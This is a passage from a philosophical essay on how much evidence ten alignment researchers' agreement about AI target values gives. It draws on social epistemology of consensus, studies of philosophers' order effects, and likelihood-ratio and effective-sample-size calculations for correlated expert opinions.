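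Huemer answers that natural selection can't explain liberal values. If these values help people reproduce, it is odd that they didn't become common in the hundreds of thousands of years before recorded history. If they don't help, selection can't be the reason people hold them. And if they began to help only recently, they have spread far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. American states had racial segregation laws until the 1960s, and the change in attitudes since then didn't come from racists having fewer children. Street can accept much of this, since she allows that culture and reflection also shape values, but she can add that reflection has to start from values people already hold, and that evolution influenced those.

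Huemer also compares ethics with mathematics. One worry about moral facts is that they don't seem to cause anything, including people's beliefs about them. The same is true of mathematical facts, and people know plenty of mathematics. The comparison shows that knowledge without a causal link is possible, but mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line, while people who disagree about morality can rarely identify the exact step where their opponent went wrong.

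Dale and Saad think arguments against all moral beliefs at once are the least plausible, and narrower ones may matter more for the ten researchers' description. One narrower argument is that people give animals little weight because they evolved to favour their own group. This argument would not undermine the researchers' concern for animals, which goes against the bias, although Cofnas might trace that concern to evolved empathy. The part of the description about leaving people in charge is easier to debunk, because members of any species that favours its own kind would want to stay in control, whether or not that was best. But the researchers may have a different reason, which is that people need to be able to correct an AI system whose values turn out to be wrong. The reader can find out by asking them whether they would still want people in charge if they were sure the system's values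 were good.

### Whether reflection leads to one view

If enough reflection would bring everybody to the same view, agreement among thoughtful people could be an early sign of that convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people could correct their factual mistakes and still disagree about what the best future would be. They accept that better information would settle some disputes, such as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

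They think that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange, or even alien. People might then believe it without wanting to act on it, just as many already believe they should give more to charity but don't want to. Others might prefer not to find out what the correct view is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people's reflection to lead to the same views if moral truth depends on attitudes. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, including ones that nobody has had yet. They might also reflect in different ways. For example, both might be drawn to a simple theory which implies that a surgeon should kill one healthy person to save five with his organs. One might accept that implication because the theory is so simple, while the other finds it repugnant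 enough to reject the theory, without either making an error of fact or logic.

Researchers who all endorse "whatever we would value after long reflection" as a target may therefore be committed to different outcomes. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a nearly ideal future, which is a demanding standard. People who reflect in very different ways could still all conclude that an AI system should not torture anyone.

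In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the expectation of convergence altogether. They think that much disagreement comes from different interests, ways of life, histories and positions in society, and that correcting people's errors would not remove it. They compare progress to sewing a quilt rather than to seeing a truth more clearly, and suggest that the "single true vision" may be a philosophical artifact. In their view, groups with different outlooks make progress by working out rules and institutions that let them live together and cooperate. For example, neighbours of different religions can agree on when to stop playing loud music without agreeing about God.

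If so, the ten researchers have described the outlook of one group among many, and the question is whether other groups could live with AI systems built on it. This view rests partly on the fact that deep disagreements have lasted throughout history, which is weak evidence against moral truth because people also disagreed for centuries about what causes disease. The view also relies on valuing peaceful coexistence, and some groups would rather win than coexist. If researchers all favour coexistence, one can ask why they agree about that too.

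### Alignment researchers as judges of values

The weight of the researchers' endorsements also depends on how good the researchers are at moral judgement. Experiments on philosophers give some indication of how training affects moral judgement, since academic philosophers usually have more practice in moral argument than people who train AI systems.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two actions, presented in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One action, Switch, was to divert a runaway boxcar from a track where it would kill five people to one where it would kill one. The other was either Push, which was to save the five by pushing a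 hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, which was to save them by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

Order shouldn't affect whether two actions are equally bad, but it had a large effect on the answers. The table shows the percentage of people who gave both actions the same rating.

| Group | Actions compared | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
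| All respondents | Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | Switch and either Push or Drop | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | Switch and either Push or Drop | 42% | 52% |

People tended to match their rating of Switch to the rating they had just given Push or Drop. Philosophers did this about as much as everyone else. Ethics specialists shifted more than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference could be due to chance.

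Wording also affected respondents' choices between two responses to a disaster, one with a certain result and one a gamble. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tried to make people think harder. They told a random half to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These people spent about twice as long on the cases, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who knew the cases well, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, other studies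 have since confirmed that order affects philosophers too.

The experimenters randomised the order, so errors from this effect would be in opposite directions and largely cancel out in an average over many people. But if everyone in a field encounters the same thought experiments in the same order, perhaps because they all start with the same book, their errors will be in the same direction and look like agreement.

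The results for general principles were more encouraging. After the cases, respondents said whether killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. In a study published in 2012, the order of the cases had changed philosophers' answers. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first said it was worse, compared with 62% of those who saw it second, which is no clear difference. Because the ten researchers endorsed a general description, these figures may be a better guide to the researchers' judgments than the ratings of single cases. However, philosophers who had seen Push and those who had seen Drop gave different answers about another principle, which concerned harming someone face to face.

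There is a reasonable case that some people are better moral judges than others. Huemer points out that people differ in how good they are at mathematics, writing and remembering history, so if moral judgement is a way of finding things out, it would be amazing if they didn't differ in that too. Philosophers do well on tests of reasoning. *One Way To Do Philosophy*, a post on the philosopher Nick Byrd's website, reports a study of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training scored up to three times better on tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of simple mathematical problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite another study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers.

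Moral expertise may therefore show more in long arguments than in quick verdicts. A mathematician can guess wrong at first and still arrive at a correct proof after a year of colleagues' objections. An experiment that makes people think for fifteen seconds can't test whether years of objections and replies improve moral views. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising and were still inclined to think that order would have little effect on people with enough expertise. The ten endorsements are therefore stronger evidence if the researchers can describe the best objections to their view and say what they changed in response.

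Alignment researchers are also better placed than most moral philosophers to judge how often training produces goals that nobody intended, which partly determines whether people should be able to switch off an AI system. They have no such advantage in judging whether a chicken's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human. A researcher who endorses the whole description of target values is therefore relying on both technical knowledge and moral opinions that may be no better than the reader's.

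### What unsettled metaethics does to the evidence

Wei Dai (2025), in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, draws on the standard advice in cryptography against deploying a cipher you invented yourself without extensive review and a consensus that it is likely to be secure. Dai thinks people should be equally cautious about their own theories of what values are before building important systems that depend on them. In the LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) podcast's reading of the post, Dai recalls a research department that wanted to show that a random-number generator was insecure. None of its three full-time cryptographers specialised in attacking that kind of system. Many alignment researchers are at least as far from being specialists in metaethics as those cryptographers were from being specialists in such attacks.

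In posts from November and December 2025, Dai argues that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of values, but that every proposed account of them rests on flawed or inconclusive arguments, so a good alignment researcher should be uncertain. If moral realism is true, perhaps an AI system should look for moral truths and follow them even when they conflict with what people want, but building such a system could be a disaster if realism is false. Similarly, if people can't be mistaken about their own values, AI doesn't need to help them think about values, but leaving out that help could be disastrous if they can be mistaken. Dai suspects that many researchers make one of these assumptions without noticing.

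One reply is that developers could divide the work, with some AI systems doing philosophical research and others following instructions. No single system would then have to act on a theory of what values are. But people would still have to decide what to do with the research.

If Dai is right, researchers' confident agreement on a target is suspect when the target makes sense only under one account of values. Agreement to avoid irreversible decisions until people understand more would be easier to trust, because someone unsure about metaethics could also endorse it. A consensus in metaethics would also be weaker evidence than one in cryptography, because no moral theory can fail as clearly as a cipher can. A successful attack shows everyone that a cipher is broken, so one that survives years of attacks has passed a real test.

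The reader can include her own uncertainty in the calculation. Leave aside the possibility that nothing is correct, and suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the researchers have some access to moral truth. If they do, the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 apply, and the endorsements are conditionally independent. If they don't, each would endorse the description with probability 0.8 whether or not it was correct. The likelihood ratio for all ten endorsements is then:

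0.8¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 2

This would move her from 50% to about 67%, instead of the 99.9% she reached without the doubt about access. However many researchers agree, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that they have no access, which is 2 here. If she put that probability at 10%, the ten endorsements would take her to about 91%. To go much higher, she would need better evidence that the researchers can tell good values from bad ones, which further endorsements would not provide.

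## Comparing the possible explanations of a consensus

Some of that evidence can come from asking why the ten researchers agree. Miller treats this as an inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds gnawed cheese in the cupboard and a hole under it can conclude that there is a mouse without seeing one. Similarly, a reader who can't tell whether the description of a good outcome is correct can still ask what would best explain the researchers' agreement. If the best explanation is that they know the description is correct, the consensus is what Miller calls knowledge-based.

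Comparing explanations of a consensus relies on background knowledge. A court can infer guilt from fingerprints because its members know how people usually commit crimes. People know much less about how anyone arrives at correct values, so the reader's comparison will be rougher.

Members of a consensus that isn't knowledge-based can still have good reasons for their view, but the reader can't count their agreement as another reason.

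### Luck, misfortune and ulterior purposes

Miller describes three ways a consensus can fall short of knowledge, one of which is luck. Someone who glances at a stopped watch when it happens to show the right time forms a true belief, but would have formed a false one at almost any other moment. Suppose the ten researchers took their view from the only book on the subject in the library where they trained, and the librarian could just as easily have bought one that defended the opposite view. Even if the book is right, the researchers hold a true view only by luck.

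Another explanation is what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which something systematically misleads people and they have little or no chance of finding out. The cause can be a shared prejudice, or several different biases that lead to the same false belief. Miller's example is Charles Darwin, who in 1871 repeatedly relied on the accepted belief that "savages" were less intelligent than Europeans. Miller doubts that an upper-class man raised in Victorian England could have seen these people differently. Darwin also thought that women were less intelligent than men, but Miller does not attribute this to misfortune. Darwin knew women as able as men and was arguing against contemporaries who thought the sexes equal, so he had the means to correct himself. The ten researchers may lack such means. If none of them has ever had a serious conversation with someone who thinks people should not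 stay in charge of their future, a mistake on that point could last a long time.

The remaining possibility is that people agree on a statement to achieve something, although they know that the evidence for it is insufficient. Miller calls this a non-cognitive consensus. Experts may want to influence a policy, protect their standing or attract funding, and may think that presenting a united position will help. They would then sign the statement whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio for their signatures is about 1.

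### The geneticists' report of 1956

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) describes a real case of experts hiding their disagreement. In the 1950s the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group of leading geneticists to help decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Their 1956 report presented a united position, but they disagreed deeply about what range of doses was safe. Miller reports that Beatty found two motives for hiding this. The geneticists feared that if they seemed divided, physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety, and they believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

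Part of their disagreement was about values. *Of Epistemes and Insects* draws on an account by the geneticist James Crow, who said the committee's major dispute was over whether to estimate risk from genetic load, the loss of fitness (success in surviving and reproducing) that harmful mutations cause in a population. Many members thought it misleadingly simple to equate human welfare with fitness. Hermann Muller, who had helped develop the genetic load argument, saw the difficulty but knew no other way to add up the effects of mutations far into the future. The report used the argument alongside other considerations, and this compromise allowed both Muller and Theodosius Dobzhansky, who still disagreed with him on some points, to sign it. A reader who saw only the signatures could easily have thought the committee agreed about how to measure harm to future people.

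The geneticists accepted a position that some of them did not fully believe. Believing a claim means feeling that it is true, which people can't do at will. They can, however, choose to accept a claim, or take it for granted in their reasoning, because doing so serves a goal. In the 18th century, for example, some scientists believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, while others reasoned with the idea without committing to the fluid's existence. Miller argues that a group's consensus is always acceptance, in which the members agree to let a claim stand as the group's position and to defend it when they speak for the group.

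Acceptance isn't necessarily dishonest, and a scientific consensus can be knowledge-based even if some members merely accept it, provided they do so because it fits the evidence. People often accept claims about values for other reasons. *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter, 2014) distinguishes a moral community's task of working out what is valuable from its task of acting together. A team that has to release a chatbot on Friday may adopt a rule about medical advice that none of them thinks is quite right. Their agreement is poor evidence that the rule is right, though it is good evidence that they find it tolerable.

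The way a group writes its statement can also hide what its members think. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023) argues that consensus reports tend to sink to the "lowest common denominator". For its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so it left the contribution out, and the projected rise was well below what scientists later observed. *Minority Reports* proposes that groups without a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's. But permission to dissent may not be enough. The US National Institutes of Health allowed minority reports from the expert panels it ran from 1977 to 2013, and only three appeared across more than 160 consensus reports.

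If the ten researchers signed the description jointly, the reader would learn more by asking each of them privately what they would change if they were writing it alone.

### Miller's three conditions

Miller gives three conditions which together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

The members must share standards, meaning they use key terms in the same way and accept the same basic assumptions and kinds of evidence. Otherwise they may not have agreed on anything. Miller's example is the consensus document of the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which left terms such as "reproductive rights" and "women's empowerment" open to different interpretations. According to one sociologist, this allowed very different groups to act as if they agreed.

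The consensus must also rest on varied lines of evidence that seem to agree. If the same pattern appears in a sample under several types of microscope, a fault in one instrument is unlikely to explain it. In a lawsuit over a toxic chemical, toxicologists can offer animal studies and epidemiologists studies of human populations. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to produce the same mistake. Miller requires only that the evidence *seem* to agree, because experts have several ways of combining different kinds of evidence and none is best in every respect. But the condition fails if members ignore or suppress contrary evidence.

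Finally, the members must be socially diverse. Miller asks readers to imagine a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in the open air. But tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all the studies. The evidence is still varied, but the companies' money may explain it better than the truth does. To rule this out, the consensus would have to include researchers without ties to the industry, and non-smokers as well as smokers.

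Diversity also protects against influences that nobody has thought of, much as randomly assigning patients to treatments in a clinical trial helps balance out unknown differences between them. In the 1920s, the US government gave newly arrived immigrants intelligence tests that required knowledge of American culture. A tester who had grown up in another country would have been more likely to notice the problem. Likewise, ten researchers from similar homes might all picture a flourishing life as one with an interesting career and plenty of personal choice, and not notice that they had left out duties to parents or to God.

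Some philosophers think Miller asks for too much diversity, since science has produced good theories while largely excluding women and many ethnic groups. Miller answers that diversity comes in degrees and that some past consensuses may have deserved less trust than they received. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can keep bias in check without social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to reach a disciplined judgement. His alternative is more promising in medicine than in ethics, because ethics has no equivalent of a randomised trial. A reader judging a consensus about values therefore has to rely more on diversity.

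### Whether different biases can produce agreement

Tucker's account, which Miller discusses, uses only social conditions. The consensus must be uncoerced. The Soviet consensus on Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation fails this condition, because scientists could be sent to labour camps for rejecting the theory. The group must be heterogeneous, so that no bias, interest or ideology shared within a subgroup could explain why that subgroup agrees. It must also be large. An outsider can check these conditions without assessing the researchers' arguments.

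Tucker considers ten people too few to rule out hidden biases. Vridar's blog post *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (2025) quotes him as writing that small groups "can never be sufficiently heterogeneous" to exclude them. Even ten people from ten countries may share an influence that nobody thought to check.

Even a large and varied group can agree for bad reasons if different biases favour the same answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. The real cause was bacteria, as Barry Marshall tried to show in 1984 by infecting himself and taking antibiotics. Miller thinks several separate factors sustained the mistake. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, standard physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from patients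 who needed antacids for years than from patients cured by one course of antibiotics. Miller adds a moral example in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most fundamental doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and he thinks this agreement doesn't make their view more credible.

Tucker thinks such coincidences are improbable and become more so as the number of separate biases grows. Miller replies that this is true only of complete agreement. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of holding a belief, the probability that all 100 hold it is 0.6%, but the probability that at least 90 do is about 99%.

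Miller's calculation assumes that every person's influences strongly favour the same answer. If each person were equally likely to go either way, the probability that at least 90 of the 100 would hold the belief would be less than one in ten million billion. It therefore matters which way the likely biases point. Many favour leaving people in charge of their future. An employee of an AI company may like the idea because customers want products they can control, a civil servant because it preserves the authority of governments, and almost anyone because people tend to favour their own kind. A very mixed group could therefore agree on it without any insight. Biases about animals are more divided. People who eat meat have a motive to give animals little weight, while people who love their pets may be inclined to give them more. If a mixed group agreed that animals' interests matter, bias would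 be a less convincing explanation.

### What dissent adds

John Stuart Mill argued that people need dissent to correct wrong views and to justify right ones. Someone who has never heard a good objection to a view doesn't know whether the view could survive one. It is better if the objector is sincere. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* reports a finding that groups with genuine disagreement performed better than groups with devil's advocates. Researchers who have argued about human control with a colleague who would really prefer to hand power to a wise AI system have tested their view more thoroughly than researchers who took turns playing that part.

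Beatty and Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, and a minority that the others can't easily dismiss makes the discussion better. Even members who still disagree with the conclusion can accept it as the group's position because the discussion was adequate.

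In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence than unanimity. He compares two explanations of an agreement. Once a majority has formed, the other experts may follow it, which would tend to produce complete agreement. If experts instead think for themselves, a few will probably make mistakes, so even a true theory will usually have some opponents. Unanimity therefore makes it more likely that the experts followed the majority.

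In Dellsén's example, an outsider knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the other 49 just follow the majority. If they don't, each has a 90% chance of accepting a true theory and a 10% chance of accepting a false one. If the theory is true and the 49 judge it independently, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it and an 18% chance that exactly 44 do. After adding assumptions about how much support following the majority would produce, Dellsén finds that support from 95 of the 100 experts is the strongest possible evidence for the theory, while support from all 100 is only about as strong as support from 86.

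We can do a similar calculation for the ten researchers. Suppose there is a 10% chance they conform to one another, in which case their statements don't depend on whether the description is correct. Otherwise, their statements are conditionally independent, and the earlier probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 apply. The table shows the likelihood ratios.

| Result | If conformity always produces ten endorsements | If conformity produces nine endorsements one time in five |
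|---|---|---|
| Ten endorse | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Nine endorse | 171 | 12 |

A reader who started at 50% would move to 66% or 69% if all ten endorsed the description, but to 99% or 92% if one refused. On these numbers, unanimity would be better evidence than a single refusal only if conformity produced exactly one refusal more than about 71% of the time.

*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a related result with a mathematical model of a court. If something can compromise the judges so that they agree regardless of guilt, a unanimous verdict raises the probability that they are compromised. When that probability is high enough, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence of guilt than a split one.

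Dellsén doesn't claim that dissent helps on matters where experts are very unlikely to be wrong, such as whether the Earth is round. Dissent is also evidence only against conformity, not against every kind of bias. People who share a bias can disagree now and then without being any less biased. If there is a 50% chance that the researchers have no access to moral truth, as in the last section's calculation, nine endorsements and ten both give a ratio of about 2.

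In earlier work, Dellsén argued that disagreement on other questions in the same field can also strengthen a consensus. If the ten researchers argue openly about which safety methods work and how soon powerful AI will arrive, but agree about the target, they are less likely to be agreeing just to keep the peace.

### Lines of evidence in ethics

Miller and Tucker developed their accounts mainly for empirical science. The condition about evidence is the hardest to apply to values, because ethics has no microscopes or hospital records. There are at least three candidates for a line of evidence, which the claim that animals' interests matter can illustrate:

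- Intuitions about cases. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to set fire to a cat for fun.
- Theoretical arguments. If pain is bad for whoever feels it, it is hard to see why the species of the sufferer should make it unimportant.
- The historical record of moral error. People have often denied moral concern to those they profited from exploiting, and later generations have concluded that they were wrong. People who profit from farm animals could be making the same mistake.

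All three lines of evidence support the claim, but they are separate only if an error in one would not carry over to the others. Theoretical arguments often depend on intuitions, because philosophers test theories against cases and tend to drop or repair a theory that permits something repugnant. If three theories all forbid torture, this may be because their defenders would have rejected any theory that allowed it. In that case, the theories' agreement doesn't show that the intuition against torture is correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers consider cases can affect the general principles they endorse, which is some evidence that errors in intuitions spread to theories.

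A theoretical argument is more independent when it leads people to a conclusion they did not want. Suppose a researcher who enjoys eating chicken and has never felt much sympathy for birds concludes, from premises she accepted for other reasons, that their suffering matters. Her intuitions about chickens can't explain her conclusion. The argument is also partly empirical, because whether chickens feel pain depends on their nerves and behaviour.

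The historical record has a similar mixture. People have to use their present moral views to call slavery a moral error, so the record can't fully confirm those views. But many past attitudes also relied on factual claims, like the belief about intelligence that Darwin repeated, and evidence can refute these without moral intuition. If such false beliefs often suited the people who held them, that is a reason to be suspicious of convenient factual beliefs today, such as the belief that fish feel no pain, though it doesn't show how much weight a fish's pain should have.

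Muller, who signed the radiation report, was a lifelong eugenicist with plans for humanity's future. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how in the early 1960s he became obsessed with setting up a sperm bank to preserve the genes of Nobel Prize winners and other eminent scientists. Critics objected to his idea that humankind could be perfected without limit, and asked who would have the authority to choose. Muller knew far more about genes than most of them did, but that didn't make him a better judge of either question. One case can't show how often experts go wrong about values, but it is a reason to check whether the ten researchers' confidence in their target comes from their technical skill.

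Varied evidence is easier to find for the parts of a target that depend on facts. For example, experiments on AI systems, mathematical analysis of training methods and the history of unaccountable governments all bear on the argument that people need to be able to correct AI systems. A mistake in one would not automatically affect the others. But none of them settles whether people should stay in charge of a system they know has good values.

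To find out how many lines of evidence the ten researchers have, the reader can ask each of them for their reasons, and then whether they would keep their view if they had to give up a particular intuition. If all ten would drop their view after giving up the same intuition, they share one line of evidence.

### Shared standards and diversity

Miller's conditions may seem to conflict. People with different backgrounds tend to have different ideas of what counts as good evidence, so a group that insists on common standards is likely to lose some of its diversity. But a group that welcomes everyone may agree only by accident, because its members hold the same view for unrelated reasons. The philosopher Steve Fuller thinks a genuine consensus requires its members to understand the theory in the same way.

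Miller replies that they need to share much less than that. Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Some think it describes many parallel worlds, and others think it leaves out hidden variables. But they all use the same mathematics, which commits them to the same calculations. Their consensus covers the predictions, and they can differ about the rest. By the same reasoning, the reader could limit the researchers' consensus to what all ten accept in practice, for example that an AI system should not stop people from switching it off.

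However, Miller's reply works only if people do share the relevant standards. He gives the example of intuitionists, mathematicians who reject a proof that something exists if it doesn't show how to construct it. If members of a group disagree about which proofs count, he doesn't credit the group with a knowledge-based consensus. Such disagreements are common in ethics. For example, people disagree about whether the case of the surgeon and the five patients refutes a simple moral theory.

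Fuller also objects that members' reasons may contradict one another. One researcher might want people in charge because there is no moral truth for an AI system to discover, and another because there is a moral truth and people are best placed to discover it. At least one of them is wrong. Miller answers that reasons for accepting a claim need to be consistent only in relation to a goal the group shares. Scientists can share the goal of finding a theory that fits the observations, so evidence still constrains what they accept. The two researchers may share only the goal of building a system both can tolerate. Their agreement would then be a reasonable basis for working together, but it would give little reason to think that either of them is right about values.

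## Calculating what correlated opinions are worth

Knowing roughly why the ten researchers agree still leaves the reader to work out how many independent opinions their agreement is worth.

### People who follow others

By Goldman's rule, a second endorsement adds weight only if it is more likely when the first person is right than when the first person is wrong. Suppose that Ada, one of the ten, would endorse the description with probability 0.6 if it were correct and 0.4 if it were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Her colleague Ben goes along with 90% of what Ada endorses, whether or not she is right. The ratio for both endorsements is then:

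(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 1.5

Ben's agreement therefore adds no evidence. If he instead agreed with 90% of Ada's correct views but only 60% of her mistaken ones, the second fraction would be 0.9 / 0.6 and the combined ratio would be 2.25, the same as if he had formed his views independently and was as reliable as she is.

In *Experts*, Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are as reliable as he is, but their agreement adds no evidence to his opinion. For the same reason, Goldman doesn't think a layperson would have to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. He assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions, so a smaller group of scientists could provide more evidence.

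Two philosophers have objected that following someone isn't always like this. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but rejects the general rule that dependent opinions are worthless, and thinks this affects how people should treat rumours. A rumour that has passed through five people, each of whom would have refused to repeat something absurd, has survived five weak checks. Jennifer Lackey, as Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence*, objects that people can depend on a source autonomously, by checking whether it is reliable, watching for contrary evidence and comparing what they hear with what they already believe.

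In Barnett's example, Chad copies from Beth on a logic exam, and Beth is right five times out of six. An outsider who sees only Beth's answer should be 83% confident in it. If Chad copies blindly, his matching answer should leave that confidence unchanged. If he were as good as Beth and had instead solved the problem independently, his matching answer should raise it to 96%. Barnett also imagines that Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it, and catches half of her mistakes. Provided he never changes a correct answer, his agreement should then raise the outsider's confidence to 91%.

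Goldman's rule already allows for this, because checking makes Chad less likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "dependence" means. Barnett suggests asking whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty, in which case the second adds nothing.

This can happen even when nobody copies. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. They all say that a certain chicken is male. One person, who uses an equally good method based on head movements, says it is female. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree even if each had discovered the method alone. Researchers who have never met could be in a similar position if they all test moral claims against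 the same few thought experiments, although people apply such methods less consistently than Barnett's chicken-sexers.

Alignment researchers often agree because one of them has persuaded another. In that case, Barnett suggests asking how likely the second person was to accept a bad argument. If Ada is charismatic and Ben has accepted everything she has proposed, his agreement is weak evidence that she is right. It would be stronger evidence if he could describe two of her arguments that he rejected.

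Agreement can also be worth more than it would be between independent people. If Beth and Chad almost never make mistakes on the same kind of problem, an answer they share is very likely to be right. In Barnett's extreme case, they disagree as often as is possible given their accuracy and never share a wrong answer, so any answer they agree on must be right. A livestock farmer and an animal-rights campaigner who agree about how an AI system should treat hens come closer to this than two campaigners do.

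### Ten independent opinions

If all ten researchers are like Ada and their opinions are conditionally independent, the reader can multiply their ratios. Two endorsements give 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. Ten give 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 98%. Each researcher is only slightly better than a coin toss, but ten such people would very rarely all make the same mistake independently.

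With these probabilities, a refusal counts against the description as much as an endorsement counts for it. If seven endorsed it and three refused, three of the endorsements would cancel the refusals and the remaining four would give about 5 to 1.

### The effective number of opinions

If ten thermometers, each with a small fault of its own, hang on the same sunny wall, the sun makes all of them read too high. Averaging the ten readings reduces the error from the individual faults, since some faults raise the reading and others lower it, but it doesn't reduce the error from the sun. An eleventh thermometer on the same wall wouldn't help much.

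Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem mathematically. They showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on this number is often "remarkably low". If every pair of sources has the same correlation, the effective number of opinions is:

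n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means one person's error gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means their errors rise and fall together exactly.

The formula can be derived from the thermometer example. Suppose the error in one reading has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 1. A share r of that variance comes from the sun, and the remaining 1 − r comes from the thermometer's own fault. Averaging n readings leaves the sun's share unchanged and divides the rest by n, so the average has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n. The average of k independent readings has an error variance of 1/k. Setting the two variances equal and solving for k gives the formula.

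| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many people there are. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts count as 3.3 independent ones, and asking nine hundred more would make almost no difference.

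The formula assumes that equally reliable people are estimating a number, such as a temperature, and that their errors average zero over many questions. Clemen and Winkler focused particularly on errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because this makes the mathematics manageable and often gives a reasonable approximation.

The ten researchers gave a yes-or-no answer, so the formula is only a rough guide to what their endorsements are worth. One way to apply it is to raise the ratio for a single endorsement to the power of the effective number. At r = 0.3, ten endorsements with a ratio of 1.5 are worth about 1.5^2.7, or 3 to 1, instead of the 58 to 1 they would be worth if independent. At r = 0.6, they are worth 1.9 to 1. A reader who started at 50% would move to 75% in the first case and 65% in the second.

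### Unanimity and a hidden common source

Dellsén's argument about unanimity suggests that extra agreement can make a claim less credible, although the table may give the impression that it is at worst useless. A similar calculation shows how this effect depends on the size of the group.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that one source fixed everybody's view regardless of the truth. The source could be an essay that they all read as students, or an early opinion that everyone else followed. It was as likely to oppose the description as to endorse it. If there was no such source, the researchers judged independently, and each had a 90% chance of being right. The likelihood ratio for ten endorsements out of ten is:

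(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1¹⁰) ≈ 3.8

The table shows the results for groups of other sizes. The last column is for a reader who started out 50% confident in the description.

| Unanimous endorsements | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the common source explains them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 20% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 23% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 50 | 1.04 | 98% |

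Unanimous endorsement by ten researchers is weaker evidence that the description is correct than endorsement by one researcher alone, and unanimous endorsement by fifty is almost no evidence. Even if the description is correct, the probability that fifty independent researchers all endorse it is only about 0.5%, compared with 50% if their opinions come from a common source. A common source is therefore a much better explanation of their unanimity, and by assumption its influence is unrelated to whether the description is correct.

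In their 2016 paper *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues analysed several cases of this kind and found that even a small chance of a systematic failure makes high confidence surprisingly hard to reach. The alignment researchers' case is similar. If the chance of a common source were 1% instead of 20%, ten endorsements would be worth about 70 to 1, but fifty would still be worth only 2 to 1.

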